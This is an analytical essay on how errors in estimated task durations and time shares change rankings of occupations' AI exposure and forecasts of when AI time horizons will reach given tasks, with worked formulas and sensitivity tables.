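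Bouquet and Sheffi assume that durations within a job rarely differ by more than ten to one. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the middle 80% of workers' answers run from half an hour to 25 hours, a ratio of 50. Some of that spread comes from differences between job families, such as engineering and healthcare support. With those differences removed, and assuming durations follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the longest of 20 tasks would typically take about 120 times as long as the shortest. If workers' errors were as large as those of METR's estimators, correcting for them would lower the ratio to about 15, which is still above Bouquet and Sheffi's limit.

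The Gini coefficient puts frequency and duration on the same scale. It is 0 when all tasks have equal values and 1 when one task accounts for the whole total. Bouquet and Sheffi report an average of 0.355 for frequency shares within an occupation. The spreads estimated above imply a coefficient for durations of about 0.39 after allowing for workers' errors and 0.63 without it. Durations therefore seem to vary at least as much as frequencies. The estimate is rough because the survey covers only text-based work and a job family is broader than an occupation.

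The negative correlation that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found between how often workers do a task and its share of their time is probably too strong. A task that workers do twice as often gets a smaller time share only if each instance takes less than half as long. This can happen, but the linear program produces this result too easily because it gives little or no time to an occupation's shortest tasks, which are often the most frequent. For example, it could assign no time to phone calls for a receptionist who answers the phone all day.

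The results for frequency are also hard to reconcile. Core tasks have an average importance between 3 and 5, so multiplying by importance can change their relative weights by a factor of 1.7 at most. Frequencies often differ by more than that, so ranking core tasks by importance times frequency should give nearly the same order as ranking them by frequency alone. Yet the product agrees well with the time shares in 575 occupations, while frequency alone does so in very few. Leaving out supplemental tasks may explain part of it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, but they have released their code, so other researchers can check.

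Bouquet and Sheffi's shares have a rank correlation of 0.56 with importance and 0.38 with core status. These correlations don't settle the dispute, because a task can be important and frequent without taking much time.

For now, the survey evidence favors including durations. The best reason to distrust frequency shares is that the durations workers report vary widely, and the −0.32 figure adds little to that evidence.

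### How independent the agreement is

The two leading sets of estimates rely on language models, Claude and GPT-5.2, which were trained on similar text and may therefore make the same mistakes.

A simple calculation suggests that the sources agree partly because they make the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, the correlation between them should be about the product of their correlations with actual durations. Two equally accurate sources would each need a correlation of about 0.73 with actual durations to produce the observed 0.54. On software tickets, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with logged time, and the developers' own estimates had one of 0.50. Two sources as accurate as the developers, with unrelated errors, would have a correlation of only 0.25. O*NET tasks may be easier to rank than tickets, because they differ more in length and because Anthropic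 takes the median over many conversations. Even so, both sources are unlikely to be as accurate as their agreement would imply if their errors were unrelated.

The 70% confidence cutoff also favored agreement, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose it partly for its correlation with Anthropic's estimates. They tried only four cutoffs, so the effect may be small, but they don't report the correlations for the other three.

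Some of the evidence is more independent. The linear program's time shares include frequencies from O*NET's respondents, which Claude didn't see when it estimated weekly hours. The 52 workers who ranked tasks in five occupations also agreed with the program fairly well, with a tau between 0.50 and 0.66. The program's rho of 0.54 with Claude's transcript estimates corresponds to a tau of about 0.38, so the program agreed better with the workers. One likely reason is that the workers learned the same definition of an instance that GPT-5.2 used, while Claude estimated the time for whatever work a conversation contained.

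A stronger test would compare the durations in Mertens and colleagues' survey with model estimates for the same task statements. None of these papers reports one, but averages for broad occupation groups allow a crude version:

| Occupation group | Workers' average (hours) | Claude's average from transcripts (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 16.8 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Arts and media | 14.1 | 1.6 | 9 |
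| Legal | 10.1 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Education | 7.5 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Food preparation | 2.4 | About 0.5 | 5 |
| Healthcare support | 1.3 | About 0.5 | 3 |

The workers' and Claude's average task times put the occupational groups in a similar order, with management the longest and food preparation and healthcare support the shortest. This is encouraging, although Anthropic mostly gives figures for the groups with the longest and shortest tasks, which are the easiest to put in order. However, the workers' averages are three to nine times as long as Claude's.

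### The number of hours

Typical durations and spreads differ between the three kinds of source:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Typical duration | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | One written scenario | Median 2.75 hours, mean 10.6 | 80% of answers between 0.5 and 25 hours |
| Claude, reading transcripts | The work in one conversation | 1.4 hours | Group averages from 0.3 to 2.0 hours |
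| Gemini, reading bare task statements | Doing the task once | About 80% of tasks take eight hours or less | Three quarters have a lower bound of a day or less; for upper bounds, the same cutoff is six days |

Different ways of averaging account for part of the gap between workers and Claude. Anthropic took the median for each O*NET task before averaging, because Claude sometimes estimated that a person would need years to finish a programming task. The workers' median is therefore a fairer comparison than their mean, and it is only about twice Claude's 1.4 hours.

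The workers' and Gemini's estimates seem closer to each other. If the workers' answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of them are under eight hours, compared with 80% of Gemini's. But this may be a coincidence, because the survey left out work that doesn't fit into a 150-word scenario, while the hackathon team that used Gemini included remote tasks that take months.

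Task selection probably explains much of the remaining gap between workers and Claude. Both sources cover mostly text-based work, so they differ less in which task statements they include than in which instances of those tasks they cover. People bring Claude the parts of a job that suit a chatbot. A manager may ask for help with one page of a plan, while the survey covers the whole plan. Claude's tendency to underestimate long tasks would also widen the gap for management and law.

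The definition of an instance can matter even more. Suppose a novelist needs 600 hours to write a book. A conversation about one scene might contain 20 minutes of work. Under the prompt that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, an instance is one day's progress, perhaps four hours. A model given only "Write fiction or nonfiction prose" might estimate the time for the whole book. The longest of these answers is 1,800 times the shortest, though each is correct under its own definition of an instance.

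O*NET's frequency ratings seem to refer to smaller task instances than the survey's durations do. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that farm labor contractors perform about 1,960 task instances a year. At the survey's median of 2.75 hours each, these would take 5,390 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. Anyone who multiplies durations from one source by frequencies from another should first check that the total fits into a working year.

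Waiting time is harder to assess. The prompts for GPT-5.2 and Gemini exclude it, but Anthropic's transcript prompt doesn't mention it. Anthropic suggests that food preparation and transportation tasks may have short estimates because they involve less waiting, so some of Claude's other estimates may include it. Including waiting would make Claude's estimates too long, so it can't explain why they are the shortest. Workers may have included even more waiting, especially when they answered in days or weeks.

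None of these differences has to show up in a rank correlation. Here are two made-up sets of estimates for the same job:

| Task | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Updating a record | 15 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Preparing an invoice | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Writing a quarterly report | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Writing an annual plan | 40 hours | 4 hours |

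The rank correlation is 1 because both sources put the tasks in the same order. But their estimates for the question and the annual plan differ by a factor of ten, in opposite directions. Two of the five tasks take longer than a working day according to source A, but none do according to source B. The real sources have a rank correlation of about 0.55, so they don't fully agree even on the order.

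### What time weights do to exposure rankings

Time shares can be useful without exact hours. The clearest example is the list of occupations most exposed to AI. Newspapers and government reports have widely covered lists that count exposed tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recalculated the top 25 by share of working time, and 11 of the 25 occupations changed. They used task labels that Wan and colleagues had produced with an updated version of Eloundou's rubric.

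Nine of the eleven that dropped out were clerical or customer service jobs, such as telemarketers and insurance claims clerks. Their replacements were mostly analytical jobs, including actuaries, statisticians, economists and judicial law clerks. The table shows some of the occupations that moved in or out, and two that were never on the list:

| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of time | Top 25 |
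|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% | Entered |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% | Entered |
| Training and development managers | 35% | 89% | Entered |
| Telemarketers | 90% | 86% | Left |
| Brokerage clerks | 80% | 83% | Left |
| Insurance claims clerks | 80% | 68% | Left |
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% | Never on it |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% | Never on it |

Actuaries have many unexposed tasks, such as negotiating terms, explaining contract changes to customers and testifying before public agencies. By the linear program's estimates, these take up little of the year compared with analyzing statistics and calculating premiums. For massage therapists, the exposed tasks take up little time.

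Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to clerical tasks that are exposed but take little time. That explanation fits insurance claims clerks, but four of the eleven occupations that left the top 25, including brokerage clerks and bookkeepers, became more exposed when task time was counted. They dropped out because other occupations rose further, which raised the score needed to make the list from 73% to 87%. Telemarketers missed the new cutoff by about one percentage point.

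The time shares are too uncertain for a gap of one point to mean much. Other solutions to the linear program would move at least an hour of the seven-hour day between tasks in an average occupation. If that hour moved from exposed to unexposed tasks, the occupation's exposure would fall by about 15 points. The changes for actuaries (52 points) and massage therapists (28 points) are much larger, so their direction is easier to believe than the exact membership of the list. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show only how a different objective affects the overall distribution of exposure, so that test doesn't settle which occupations belong on the list.

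The method also pushes occupations' exposure toward 0% or 100%, because the linear program tends to assign most of the day to a few tasks. If a single task took up the whole day, those would be the only possible values. This may partly explain the paper's finding that time weights widen the gap between the most and least exposed occupations. Repeating the calculation with Claude's more even time shares would show how much of the widening remains.

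The choice of weights affects comparisons between individual occupations more than it affects broad patterns. The bottom 25 occupations stayed the same, and the correlation between exposure and the reading comprehension a job requires fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. But even with the same task labels, the frequency shares that Mouchel and colleagues use could rank a clerical job above an analytical one, while the linear program's weights could reverse the order.

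## How duration errors change forecasts based on time horizons

A forecast of when AI will be able to do a task uses the task's duration directly, so any error in the duration shifts the forecast date. Because time horizons grow exponentially, the size of the shift depends on the ratio between the estimated duration and the true one. An occupation's exposure score, by contrast, changes only if the error changes how the job's hours divide between exposed and unexposed work.

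### The crossing date

Suppose the best AI systems have a 50% horizon of H hours today, and the horizon doubles every D months. After t months, it will be H × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to a task's duration T and solving for t gives the task's crossing date:

months until crossing = D × log₂(T ÷ H)

A negative answer means the task is already within the horizon. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks. The table also uses a doubling time of seven months, which is roughly the average between 2019 and 2025 and is what the hackathon team assumed.

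| Task duration | Doublings needed | Months until crossing, D = 3.6 | Months until crossing, D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 200 hours | 2.9 | 10 | 20 |
| 600 hours | 4.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |

If a forecaster enters k × T instead of T, the logarithm splits into two parts:

D × log₂(kT ÷ H) = D × log₂(T ÷ H) + D × log₂(k)

An error in a task's estimated duration also shifts the forecast date. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an estimate twice the true duration makes the date 3.6 months too late, and an estimate ten times the true duration makes it 12 months too late. If they double every seven months, the dates are 7 and 23 months too late. These errors are the same for a 40-hour task as for a 2,000-hour one.

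By contrast, the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with how far the task's length exceeds the current horizon. Using a doubling time of 3.6 months when the right figure is 7 makes the forecast date 2 months too early for a 40-hour task and 21 months too early for a 2,000-hour task. As a rule of thumb, a doubling time that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the forecast more than a k-fold error in duration once the task is more than k times as long as the current horizon. Better duration estimates are therefore most useful for tasks that AI can almost do.

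The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four models that fit METR's earlier results about equally well but give very different forecasts. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, a 2,000-hour task would be about 17 months away instead of 22, and mistaking a 200-hour task for a 2,000-hour one would make the forecast 8 months too late instead of 12. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, the 2,000-hour task would be 29 months away and the same mistake would make the forecast 18 months too late.

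On a task's crossing date, AI succeeds half the time. METR's 80% horizon is usually about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. If the ratio is a fifth, AI reaches 80% success on the task 8.4 months after the crossing date. According to the comparison of the four models, METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, which would move the dates for 80% reliability by a year.

### A bias shared by every duration

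If every duration in a dataset is double its true value, every forecast date is 3.6 months too late. The order of the tasks and the gaps between their dates are still right. A chart of the share of tasks within reach over time would have the right shape but be shifted 3.6 months too late.

Overstating the horizon H shifts a forecast as much as overstating the task duration T by the same factor, but in the opposite direction, because the formula contains only the ratio of T to H. Several known errors in METR's horizons change forecasts only slightly. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Forecasts based on the old values were up to 1.2 months too early. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%, so forecasts that ignore those attempts are 1.3 to 2.0 months too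 late. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people, a factor of 2.3, would shift forecasts by 4.3 months.

The uncertainty about a single AI system's time horizon can be larger. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that corresponds to 13 months of progress at the current pace. Forecasters can reduce this uncertainty by starting from the trend line through many systems instead of the estimate for the latest one.

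If METR's times and the occupational durations contain the same bias, it cancels out. For example, if both leave out slow workers who give up, and both are 30% too short as a result, the ratio between them is unchanged, so the error doesn't shift the forecast date.

One possible bias in METR's times would change the doubling time instead. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, but needs more data from METR to test this. If so, METR's times for long tasks would be too short compared with its times for short ones. For example, a task that takes a typical professional ten times as long as another might appear only eight times as long in the data. Horizons would then be growing faster than they seem, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months should be about 3.2 months.

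Mistakes in converting units resemble a shared bias, except that they lengthen only the long end of the distribution. Counting a week of work as 168 hours instead of 40 multiplies the duration by 4.2 and delays the forecast date by 7.5 months. Answers that workers give in minutes or hours don't need converting, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

### Random error

Random errors make some tasks look longer than they are and others shorter. If the errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the forecast dates are right on average, because doubling a task's duration delays a date by as much as halving it advances the date. This is also a reason to combine estimates with the geometric mean. If two people estimate 10 and 40 hours, the geometric mean is 20 hours and the arithmetic mean is 25. Using the arithmetic mean would make the date 1.2 months later.

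Random errors don't cancel when a forecaster counts how many tasks are within reach. Suppose task durations follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the median duration is m and the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is σ, then

share of tasks within horizon H = Φ(ln(H ÷ m) ÷ σ)

Here Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies to the left of the point z standard deviations above its mean. Random error with standard deviation s doesn't change the median, but it increases the standard deviation the forecaster sees from σ to √(σ² + s²).

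In the next table, task durations are assumed to have a median of two hours and an actual standard deviation of 1.5. The errors have a standard deviation of 1.05, the figure METR uses for researchers' advance estimates, so the forecaster sees a standard deviation of 1.83.

| Horizon | Actual share of tasks within reach | Share according to the noisy durations |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8% | 13% |
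| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 82% | 78% |
| 27 hours | 96% | 92% |
| 200 hours | 99.9% | 99.4% |

With noisy duration data, the forecast share of tasks within reach rises too slowly as the horizon grows. It is too high while the horizon is below the median and too low once the horizon passes it. The differences look small near the top of the table, but at 27 hours nearly twice as many tasks appear out of reach with the noisy data. A forecaster using these data would expect 99% of tasks to be within reach in 8.6 months, when the correct figure is 4.6 months.

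Anyone who picks out the longest tasks in a noisy dataset makes a larger mistake, because overestimated tasks are more likely to be at the top of the list. A task's typical actual duration is

m × (recorded duration ÷ m)^λ, where λ = σ² ÷ (σ² + s²)

In this example λ is 0.67, so tasks that the dataset records as 200 hours typically take 44. Their crossing date is 2.5 months away, rather than the 10.4 months that the recorded duration implies. This error affects forecasts of which jobs AI will manage last more than it affects forecasts for the median task.

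Timing people reduces random error but doesn't remove it. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically collected about four attempts per task. If single attempts vary with a standard deviation of 0.78, the average of four is typically wrong by a factor of 1.3, which shifts the forecast by 1.4 months. Where METR had to rely on an expert's estimate, the typical error is a factor of two, which shifts it by 3.6 months.

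### Compression

Compression narrows the distribution instead of widening it, and it makes long tasks look reachable too soon. Suppose estimates halve every task's distance from two hours on a logarithmic scale:

estimated duration = 2 hours × √(actual duration ÷ 2 hours)

A 200-hour task is 100 times as long as a two-hour task. The square root of 100 is 10, so the dataset records the 200-hour task as 10 times two hours, or 20 hours.

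| Actual duration | Recorded duration | Correct crossing date | Forecast crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4 hours | Already passed | Already passed |
| 50 hours | 10 hours | In 3 months | Already passed |
| 200 hours | 20 hours | In 10 months | Already passed |
| 800 hours | 40 hours | In 18 months | In 2 months |
| 2,000 hours | 63 hours | In 22 months | In 4 months |

A forecaster would count the 200-hour task as within the 27-hour horizon, although the horizon would not reach it for about 10 months. The forecaster would also count every other task of up to 364 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work. Compression this strong speeds up the forecast as much as halving the doubling time would, because each time the horizon doubles, the longest task counted as within it becomes four times as long.

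The data make the opposite error for short tasks, overstating how long they take. A 72-second task appears as 12 minutes, which would once have made its forecast date a year too late. But time horizons passed both durations long ago, so this error no longer affects forecasts and can't offset the errors in long tasks.

It is better to treat each of a language model's estimates as a range of possible durations than to stretch the estimates to undo compression. Doubling each estimate's distance from the mean on a log scale would work if the compression were perfectly regular and its strength were known, but it can make the estimates worse when they are cautious guesses. In the example above, suppose the estimates are the best possible guesses and have half the standard deviation of the actual durations. The actual durations of tasks with the same estimate would then have a standard deviation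 of 1.3 in natural-log units. Of the tasks estimated at 20 hours, 59% would be within a 27-hour horizon, so the forecaster should count that share instead of all of them.

Random error and compression can also offset each other, because compression narrows the spread of estimates and random error widens it. On software tickets, Claude's estimates rose with actual times at a slope of about 0.46, assuming the estimates were as spread out as the actual times. With that much compression, matching the actual spread would require random errors with a typical size of a factor of 2.5. The forecast share of tasks within reach would then be right at every date, because the distribution has the right width, but the forecast would do poorly at identifying which tasks those are. A plausible national curve is therefore little evidence that the forecasts for individual occupations are accurate.

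The definition of a task can compress durations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' prompt to GPT-5.2 limited each task instance to one day. Every properly estimated duration under that limit is already within a 27-hour horizon, so a forecast that used those durations would have nothing left to predict.

### Attenuation and the doubling time

So far, the success curve has come from METR's tasks and the uncertain durations from other sources. When researchers fit the curve to uncertain durations, as Mertens and colleagues did in the MIT survey, errors in those durations also change the curve's slope.

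Random error puts some short tasks too far to the right on the horizontal axis and some long ones too far to the left. Tasks that look long are then a mixture of long and medium ones, so AI does better on them than it does on tasks that really are long. Tasks that look short include some longer ones, so AI does worse on them. The fitted curve is flatter than the real one, approximately by the factor λ from the previous formula:

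measured slope ≈ actual slope × σ² ÷ (σ² + s²)

The doubling time depends on this slope. Suppose the log-odds of success change by b for each tenfold increase in duration and rise by g each month:

log-odds of success = a + b × log₁₀(T) + g × t

Doubling T changes the log-odds by b × log₁₀(2), which is negative. To get back to the same success rate, AI needs enough months of progress to offset that loss:

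doubling time = |b| × log₁₀(2) ÷ g

If b is half its correct value, the estimated doubling time will be half its correct value too. Errors in durations have little effect on g, because release dates are known exactly. Random mistakes in judging the AI's answers distort the doubling time less, because they shrink b and g by about the same factor and the two effects mostly cancel.

For the best models in the MIT survey, b is −0.308 and g is 0.034 a month, which gives the published doubling time of 2.7 months. If workers' random errors are as large as those of METR's estimators, λ is about 0.51. Dividing b by λ gives a corrected slope of −0.60, which would raise the doubling time to 5.3 months. The length of tasks AI can complete would then be growing about half as fast as published, although AI's rate of improvement on tasks of any given length would be unchanged.

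Mertens and colleagues warn that an almost flat curve can produce a very short doubling time with hardly any improvement in AI. Their results for stricter standards of quality show the problem. The slopes below come from all 41 models and the other figures from the best models of each period:

| Standard for success | Slope | Doubling time | Time for the failure rate to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | −0.27 | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years |
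| Average worker's quality | −0.26 | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years |
| Superior quality | −0.21 | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years |

AI is improving fastest at superior-quality work when progress is measured by doubling time, but slowest when measured by failure rate, partly because so few answers met that standard to begin with. A forecaster who took the 1.6-month doubling time at face value would expect AI to reach superior quality on long tasks much sooner than one who relied on the success rates.

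Survey design also affects the slope. Before February 2026, participants saw the AI answers in a fixed order, and the slope was −0.36. After the researchers began randomizing the order, it was −0.24. With the same monthly gain, these slopes give doubling times of 3.2 and 2.1 months.

Whether to correct for attenuation depends on the source of the new task's duration. A curve fitted to workers' reports gives the best prediction for a new task whose duration also comes from a worker's report, because the flat slope already allows for errors of that size. The correction matters when the forecaster applies the curve to durations from a more accurate source, such as timed work. With the uncorrected slope, the forecast date for crossing 50% would be almost nine months too early for a task that really is ten times as long as the typical one.

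Duration errors should flatten METR's curve less because its tasks range from seconds to about 30 hours. If the logarithms of the task durations have a standard deviation of 2.5, the slope would flatten by only 9% even if each duration came from a single timed attempt. This agrees with ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time changes by less than 10% when the analysis includes uncertainty about human times.

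### The MIT simulation

Mertens and colleagues used a simulation to test whether attenuation could explain why their slope is −0.27 while METR's data give −1.08. They assumed that −1.08 was the true slope for their tasks and that the reported durations were correct. Then they multiplied the durations by random errors, fitted the curve again, and repeated this 1,000 times for each size of error. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5. They conclude that errors in durations are unlikely to explain the gap, though they can't rule out some attenuation.

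The attenuation formula gives nearly the same answer. The logarithms of the reported durations have a standard deviation of about 1.5, and a median error of a factor of 5.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.5 in the logarithms. These values give a λ of 0.26 and a slope of −0.28.

But the spread of the reported durations already includes any errors the workers made, so the actual durations must be less spread out than the simulation assumes. To flatten a slope of −1.08 to −0.27, errors would have to account for 75% of the variance in the reports, which means a standard deviation of 1.3, or a median error of a factor of 2.4. METR's estimators are typically wrong by a factor of two, which is close to that.

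Even so, random error probably can't explain the whole gap. If it did, the logarithms of the actual durations would have a standard deviation of only 0.75. The average durations of the survey's 22 job families, which range from 1.3 hours in healthcare support to 21.3 in architecture and engineering, differ by about that much, and individual workers' errors mostly average out within a family, so these differences are mostly real. That would leave almost no variation among tasks within a family, but a manager's tasks clearly don't all take the same time. A median error of a factor of two, which would make the actual slope about −0.5, is easier to believe.

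The simulation also assumes that the errors are purely random, meaning that they have nothing to do with a task's actual length or with how well AI did on it. Other kinds of error would change the slope in different ways:

| Error in the reported durations | Effect on the measured slope |
|---|---|
| Purely random | Flatter |
| Compression by half, without random error | Twice as steep |
| Best guesses that vary too little | Almost none |
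| A working day counted as 24 hours | Flatter for tasks of a day or more |
| Longer times reported when the AI answers were poor | Steeper |

Compression steepens the slope because success falls by the same amount over a shorter stretch of the axis. This could almost exactly offset the effect of random error. If workers' estimates halved the logarithmic distances between task durations and also contained random errors as large as those of METR's estimators, the measured slope would be 1.02 times the actual one, and −0.27 would need no correction.

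Counting days as 24 hours has the opposite effect. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from one hour to five days is 30% greater if five days means 120 hours instead of 40, which makes the slope over that range 23% flatter even without random error. The direction of the total error is therefore uncertain. If several workers timed the same instances, the results would show how much they disagree and whether their estimates compress the range.

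### Horizons and jobs on different clocks

Even accurate task durations can give wrong forecast dates if the time horizon is based on how long a different kind of worker takes. METR times people who are new to a project, while most estimates of occupational tasks describe someone established in the job. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the 5- to 18-fold gap METR found between newcomers' and maintainers' completion times would make forecasts 8 to 15 months too early.

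For example, suppose an established accountant needs eight hours to reconcile a set of accounts. The task seems well within a 27-hour horizon. But if a newcomer would need 40 to 144 hours, the horizon will not reach the task for another two to nine months. The range may be very different for accountants, but using an experienced worker's time should make the forecast too early wherever experience saves time.

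Differences between test tasks and real work can be larger still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that extend METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. The extended horizons rely on a general index of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI. At 80% success, they were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. If horizons double every 3.6 months, these ratios correspond to 18 and 19 months of progress.

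The gap is wider for the best systems available on September 1. Naam's reconstruction gives them an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from the reconstruction. Kinniment and colleagues' figure of 27 hours in November is for 50% success on harder tasks. At METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, the 80% horizon would be about five hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes instead of 133 times. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If no AI system could do 15% of them, regardless of length, an 80% horizon would be about five times too short on a curve with METR's usual slope.

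These adjustments don't remove the gap, and Naam's main explanation for the remainder is reasonable. Benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a program can score, while research inside a company is messier. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extended METR trend predicts. If that continues, no fixed correction will work, because the gap will keep growing.

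Forecasts also depend on which tasks METR uses. In March, Cotra guessed that horizons on software tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. The 27 hours reported in November doesn't refute this guess, because METR had moved to harder tasks. But a forecast that uses 27 hours will differ by almost seven months from one that uses 100.

For very long tasks, Cotra doubts that one person's working time is the right measure. People usually divide a project of several months into pieces, and AI agents could do the same. If a 200-hour project consisted of ten separate 20-hour pieces, each piece would already be within a 27-hour horizon. But on METR's usual slope, AI would succeed at each piece only about 56% of the time, so the chance of completing all ten on the first attempt would be 0.3%. Dividing the work helps only if someone can detect and repair the failures. Retrying alone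 may not be enough, because an AI system that fails at a task once tends to fail at it again.

Cotra suggests that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for people to work on the parts without knowing the whole plan might also take two months. The planning would then be the longest task, and AI would be able to do the project 5.7 months earlier than its total length implies.

### Errors in time shares

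An error in a task's time share doesn't move its crossing date. It changes how much work the forecaster counts when that date arrives. Consider a job with four tasks and 2,000 working hours a year:

| Task duration | Times per year | Actual time share | Share with equal durations | Share with compressed durations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2,400 | 30% | 90% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 250 | 25% | 9% | 21% |
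| 20 hours | 20 | 20% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 250 hours | 2 | 25% | 0.1% | 2% |

The time horizon is forecast to reach the 250-hour task in 11.6 months. Until then, a quarter of the job's hours are beyond the horizon, but weights that assume all tasks take equally long would put nearly all the work within it already. The forecast for the job would be badly wrong even though the date for the long task was correct.

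The last column multiplies the frequencies by durations compressed as in the earlier example. The long task then appears to take 22 hours, which puts it within the horizon, and its share falls from 25% to 2%. Both errors make the remaining human work look smaller. However, the compressed durations add up to 2,368 hours a year, so a forecaster who checked the total against the hours people work would notice the problem.

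The lognormal distribution shows how much this can matter for a whole economy. If every task occurs equally often, the share of working hours within reach follows the same curve as the share of tasks, but later:

delay = D × σ² ÷ ln(2)

With a standard deviation of 1.5, the delay is almost 12 months. It is long because a few long tasks take up much of the time. Since the formula squares the standard deviation, errors that widen or narrow the distribution have a large effect:

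| Durations used | Tasks within 27 hours | Working hours within 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 96% | 59% |
| With random error | 92% | 34% |
| Compressed by half | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The three datasets give nearly the same results when measured in tasks but completely different results when measured in hours. In practice, longer tasks are usually less frequent, which shortens the delay. If frequency fell in exact proportion to duration, every task would take up the same total time and there would be no delay. A forecast of how much work AI could do therefore needs reliable estimates of task frequency as well as duration.

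### Sensitivity of the dates

Unless otherwise noted, the table applies to a 200-hour task and a current horizon of 27 hours. The correct crossing date is 10.4 months away if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and 20.2 months away if it is 7 months. "Early" means the forecast date comes before the correct one.

| Error | Ratio | Months, D = 3.6 | Months, D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve-fitting mistake, before the correction | Up to 1.25 | Up to 1.2 early | Up to 2.3 early |
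| Failed human attempts left out of METR's times | 1.28 to 1.47 | 1.3 to 2.0 late | 2.5 to 3.9 late |
| Typical error in one researcher's estimate | 2 | 3.6 early or late | 7 early or late |
| Random errors of that size, for the date when 99% of tasks are within reach | Varies by task | 4.0 late | 7.8 late |
| One week of work counted as 168 hours | 4.2 | 7.5 late | 14.5 late |
| 50% horizon used when the job needs 80% success | 5 | 8.4 early | 16.3 early |
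| Established worker's time compared with a newcomer's horizon | 5 to 18 | 8.4 to 15.0 early | 16.3 to 29.2 early |
| Compression by half around two hours | 10 | 12.0 early | 23.3 early |
| Wrong choice between the two doubling times | 1.9 | 9.8 late | 9.8 early |
| Wrong time share | Any | No change in date | No change in date |
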